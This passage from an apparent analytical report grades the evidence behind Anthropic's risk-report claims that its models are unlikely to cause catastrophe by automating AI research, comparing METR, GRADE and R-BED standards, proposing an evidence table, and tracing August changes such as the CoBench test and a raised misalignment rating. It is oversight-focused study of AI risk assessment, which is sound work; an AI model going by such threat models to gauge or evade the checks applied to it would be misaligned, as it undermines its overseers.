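Under GRADE, Anthropic's evidence starts at "low" because the company had not shown that it tried hard to draw out the model's full ability. The selective follow-ups reduce it to "very low", the lowest level, so the small sample and coarse answer options cannot reduce it further. The claim about full automation can start at "high" once the outside evidence is included, because months of varied public use amount to a serious attempt at elicitation. It loses one level because METR's tests measure software work rather than research overall. The claim about catastrophe loses another level because little of this evidence shows how much the model accelerates work inside a laboratory.

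R-BED gives a similar answer on full automation, but only for Opus 4.6 with the tools people had used by the time of the review. The claim about catastrophe is still unresolved, because nobody stated in advance what probability would be too high, and the question of acceleration remained open.

Anthropic's own evidence was therefore not enough by the standards of METR, GRADE or R-BED. But METR accepts the final claim, GRADE supports it with low certainty, and R-BED leaves it unresolved. A company deciding what to do next needs METR's best judgement, while a regulator checking whether the company has proved its case would learn more from R-BED.

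GRADE's wording would be confusing here, because a report might have to state that there is "very low" certainty that the risk is "very low". Terms such as "weak evidence" would distinguish the certainty rating from the level of risk.

### A table that the report could print

A short table under the main claim could show how much each input contributed. METR's findings support an order like this one, but the labels are again a new judgement.

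| Input | Who produced it and who checked it | Support for the claim | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurements | METR; it has published its method | Strong | Software tasks, not research as a whole |
| Months of public use | Many independent users | Strong for full automation, weak for acceleration | Would not reveal private use |
| Usage analysis and examples of mistakes | Anthropic; METR saw them | Some | Readers cannot inspect them |
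| Monitoring of progress | Anthropic; METR saw some results | Little | Early-stage method |
| Staff survey | Anthropic; METR saw the questions and summaries of follow-ups | Little | Lowest answer was "under 50%"; selective follow-ups |
| Internal tests | Anthropic; not repeated by outsiders | None | Saturated, or above the limit for ruling the ability out |

The statement above the table might read:

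> Limited evidence suggests that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it cannot support a numerical probability. This judgement relies mainly on outside measurements and months of public use, and does not cover newer models. Signs that AI was greatly accelerating research inside a laboratory could change it.

The limit on newer models already applied in May, when METR noted that its review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

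### What had changed by August

METR had recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording that either offered an answer such as "under 1%" or let participants enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long each participant had used the model. Anthropic continued to use staff surveys, and its system card for Mythos Preview has a section on internal survey results. It is unclear whether Anthropic had adopted METR's changes to the questions by August. In October, METR still regarded polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence.

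Other parts of the case changed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), an account of the August risk report, describes a new internal test called CoBench, in which models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic has already solved. The best internal model, known as Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the saturated February tests, CoBench leaves room to measure improvement. But the test is private. Anthropic also left out tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, so the score is not the share of all such problems that Model 2 can solve.

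Anthropic also looked at acceleration in several other fields, which partly addresses METR's complaint about using AI research as a proxy. Some of this evidence was even more limited than the survey. According to thezvi, the estimate that AI had accelerated robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

Staff opinion had also changed. thezvi reports that by August, substantial numbers of engineers were saying AI could replace junior employees within several months, whereas Anthropic's published count of staff who thought so in February was zero.

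The August report focused more on acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic treated it as an early warning if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its review of the August report, METR was less sure that the models were still below this threshold.

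Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, a separate risk, from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. As thezvi points out, neither term has a strict definition, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was.

Since 29 April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. When the August report came out, the trust had not requested a review of it, though METR later reviewed its section on automated research.

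Reviewers will have less outside evidence for some newer models. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so reviewers won't have months of public use to make up for a weak survey. They would need better internal evidence to be as confident as METR was in its verdict on Opus 4.6.
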